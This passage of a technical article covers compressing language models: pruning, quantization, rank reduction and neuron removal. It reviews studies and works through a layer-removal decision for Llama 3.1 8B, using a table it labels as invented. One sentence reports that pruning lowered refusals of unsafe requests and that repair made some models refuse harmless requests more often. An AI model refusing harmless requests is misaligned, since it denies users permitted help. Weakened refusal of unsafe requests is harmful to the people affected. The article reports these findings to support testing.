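They also tested models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which need only a single-digit answer. This removes the compounding errors that complicate the earlier comparison between mathematics and trivia. Pruning damaged the arithmetic itself, reducing average accuracy to 29%, where guessing would give 10%, and repair only partly restored accuracy. A released version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed scored 13%, compared with 58% for the original, despite retraining on about 94 billion tokens.

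### Demoted or erased?

When a compressed model gives a wrong answer, it may have lost the information, or it may now rank the right answer just below another one. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *The Benchmark Illusion* by following the same questions before and after pruning. They set half of Qwen3-8B's weights, spread across the model, to zero and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages.

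The test used only questions that the original model could answer both by writing the answer and by picking it from four options. After pruning, the model could still pick the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It failed in both formats on only a few questions. If pruning had erased the answers, the model would have had to guess among the four options, and it would have picked the wrong one for about three-quarters of the questions whose answers it could no longer write.

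When the pruned model could pick the right answer but not generate it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. Normal decoding missed it because it chose the top-ranked token. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question in a smaller set. The share of questions with at least one right answer fell only from 57.0% before pruning to 56.3% after, while accuracy with normal decoding fell from 46.9% to 37.8%.

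Asked "When were the Azores discovered?", the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The pruned model still picked the right option when given the choices, and the first token of the right answer still ranked third. Wen and colleagues use this as an example of an answer that was demoted rather than erased. But 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer was vague but true. The scoring checked whether the output contained the expected text, so some of the apparent demotions may be acceptable answers in different words.

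The study has two larger limits for anyone planning to delete layers. Every prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the experiment tested how well the model could use a supplied text rather than recall a stored fact. The study also removed scattered weights, which leaves every layer partly working, rather than whole layers. Even so, smaller Qwen3 models lost the ability both to pick the answer and to write it.

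A model can also reach the right answer and keep writing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, also removed scattered weights, using models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. On math problems that one 7-billion-parameter model had originally solved, raising the share of removed weights from 50% to 60% increased unfinished attempts from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

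At 60%, that model had already stated the right answer as its conclusion in 41.4% of its unfinished attempts, typically 13% of the way through. It then often repeated earlier steps until it reached the 16,384-token limit. Raising the limit to 65,536 barely improved accuracy on a harder test. But adding a suitable direction to the residual stream, without changing the weights, made the pruned models finish more often and score higher. For these problems, the final score understated how much of the original ability had survived.

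### Lower precision, lower rank and fewer neurons

Compression can also keep every layer but store some of them less precisely. Quantization does this by rounding the weights to fewer bits. If rounding changes a matrix $W$ by a small error $E$, its output for an input $x$ changes by $Ex$. A good score after rounding shows that the model works without the finest digits of those weights, but the layer may still store many facts. A layer's sensitivity to rounding doesn't measure how much it stores either, because errors in early layers affect every later layer.

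Rank reduction replaces a matrix with a simpler one built from fewer directions. If the matrix keeps only its $r$ strongest directions, the change in its output is

$$Wx - W_r x = \sum_{i>r}\sigma_i\,u_i\,(v_i\cdot x)$$

where $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the matching output direction and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The loss is large only for inputs that lie along the discarded directions. ROME can rewrite a fact with a change of rank one, so removing a few directions could plausibly damage a handful of facts and leave the average score unchanged. A test should therefore include rare facts and look at them individually.

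Reducing a matrix's rank does not always save memory. Each MLP matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 by 14,336 entries, or 58.7 million numbers, and a maximum rank of 4,096. Storing a rank-$r$ version as two thinner matrices takes $18{,}432r$ numbers, so it saves memory only when $r$ is below about 3,186.

A third approach removes some MLP neurons from each layer. Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ing Through the Drift*, decide how many to remove from each layer based partly on how much its MLP changes the vector, a measure with some of the same weaknesses as cosine similarity. They also found that neurons chosen from the prompt can become the wrong ones as the text continues. In one example, a pruned model became incoherent when the topic changed after more than 400 tokens, a problem that a test with one-word answers would not have revealed. Their method detects such shifts and chooses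 the neurons again.

### A decision for a 32-layer model

Suppose a team wants to remove eight of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model will answer factual questions in its own words and sometimes do simple calculations.

According to Su and colleagues, removing eight layers reduces the weights from 16.1 to 12.6 gigabytes and makes the model about 1.3 times as fast. It also cuts the memory needed for each token of text from 128 to 96 kilobytes. The saving is the same whichever eight layers the team removes, so only the quality of the remaining model matters. Reasonable candidates are:

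| Layers to remove | Reason to include them |
|---|---|
| 23–30 | The deepest block that leaves the last layer in place |
| The eight-layer block with the smallest angular distance | The similarity method |
| 12–19 | A middle block, which causal tracing might suggest keeping |
| Eight layers found by a step-by-step search, with repair at each step | The best set may not be a single block |
| Several random sets of eight from layers 1–30 | Show whether the choice matters after repair |

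During the search, the team should score each version on questions like the ones users will ask. The final comparison should use separate questions whose answers don't appear in the repair data.

Before repair, the team should measure the loss on ordinary text and accuracy on known facts, with and without answer options. These results show what the deletion broke, but the team shouldn't use them to rule out a candidate, because a model with a deep block removed can score very poorly before repair and still recover well.

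After repair, the team should repeat those tests and add single-digit arithmetic, multi-step problems and long answers, counting how many never finish. It should also check safety. Dhoka and colleagues found that pruning lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests in four small models from 66–97% to 29–51%, and that repair sometimes made models refuse harmless requests more often.

All multiple-choice scores need to account for guessing. In Dhoka and colleagues' experiment, pruning reduced Llama 3.2 1B's MMLU accuracy from 32% to about 24%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The model kept 76% of its original score but showed no measurable knowledge on that test.

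For the most important test, the team could take 1,000 facts that the original model can both write and pick from four options. It also gives the unpruned model the same fine-tuning, after which that model still writes 960 of the answers. The team decides in advance to stop if a pruned model writes over 50 fewer than that. Here are some invented results after repair:

| Result | Layers 23–30 removed | Layers 12–19 removed |
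|---|---|---|
| Writes the right answer | 890 | 640 |
| Only picks it from the options | 80 | 150 |
| Does neither | 30 | 210 |
| Estimated facts lost | 40 | 280 |
| Estimated facts demoted | 70 | 80 |

The estimates assume that the model guesses when it has lost a fact, and so still picks the right option a quarter of the time. The number of lost facts is therefore the number that failed both tests divided by 0.75. For the deep block, this gives 30/0.75 = 40, and the other 70 failures to write the answer are probably demotions.

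The team should rule out the middle block, which has lost far too many facts. The deep block also misses the limit, by 20 answers, although its MMLU score has barely changed. Most of its failures are demotions, though, so a longer repair is worth trying once. Dhoka and colleagues found that repairing for about 4.5 times as many tokens improved mathematics in all four of their models but made one of them worse at calling software tools correctly. The team should therefore rerun every test after the longer repair, using new facts.

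If the deep block still misses the limit, the team should not remove eight layers. Removing four would save about 1.7 gigabytes and make the model at most 1.14 times as fast. If memory matters more than speed, storing the weights of 16 layers at 8 bits instead of 16 would save the same 3.5 gigabytes as removing eight layers. The compressed model would have to pass the same tests.
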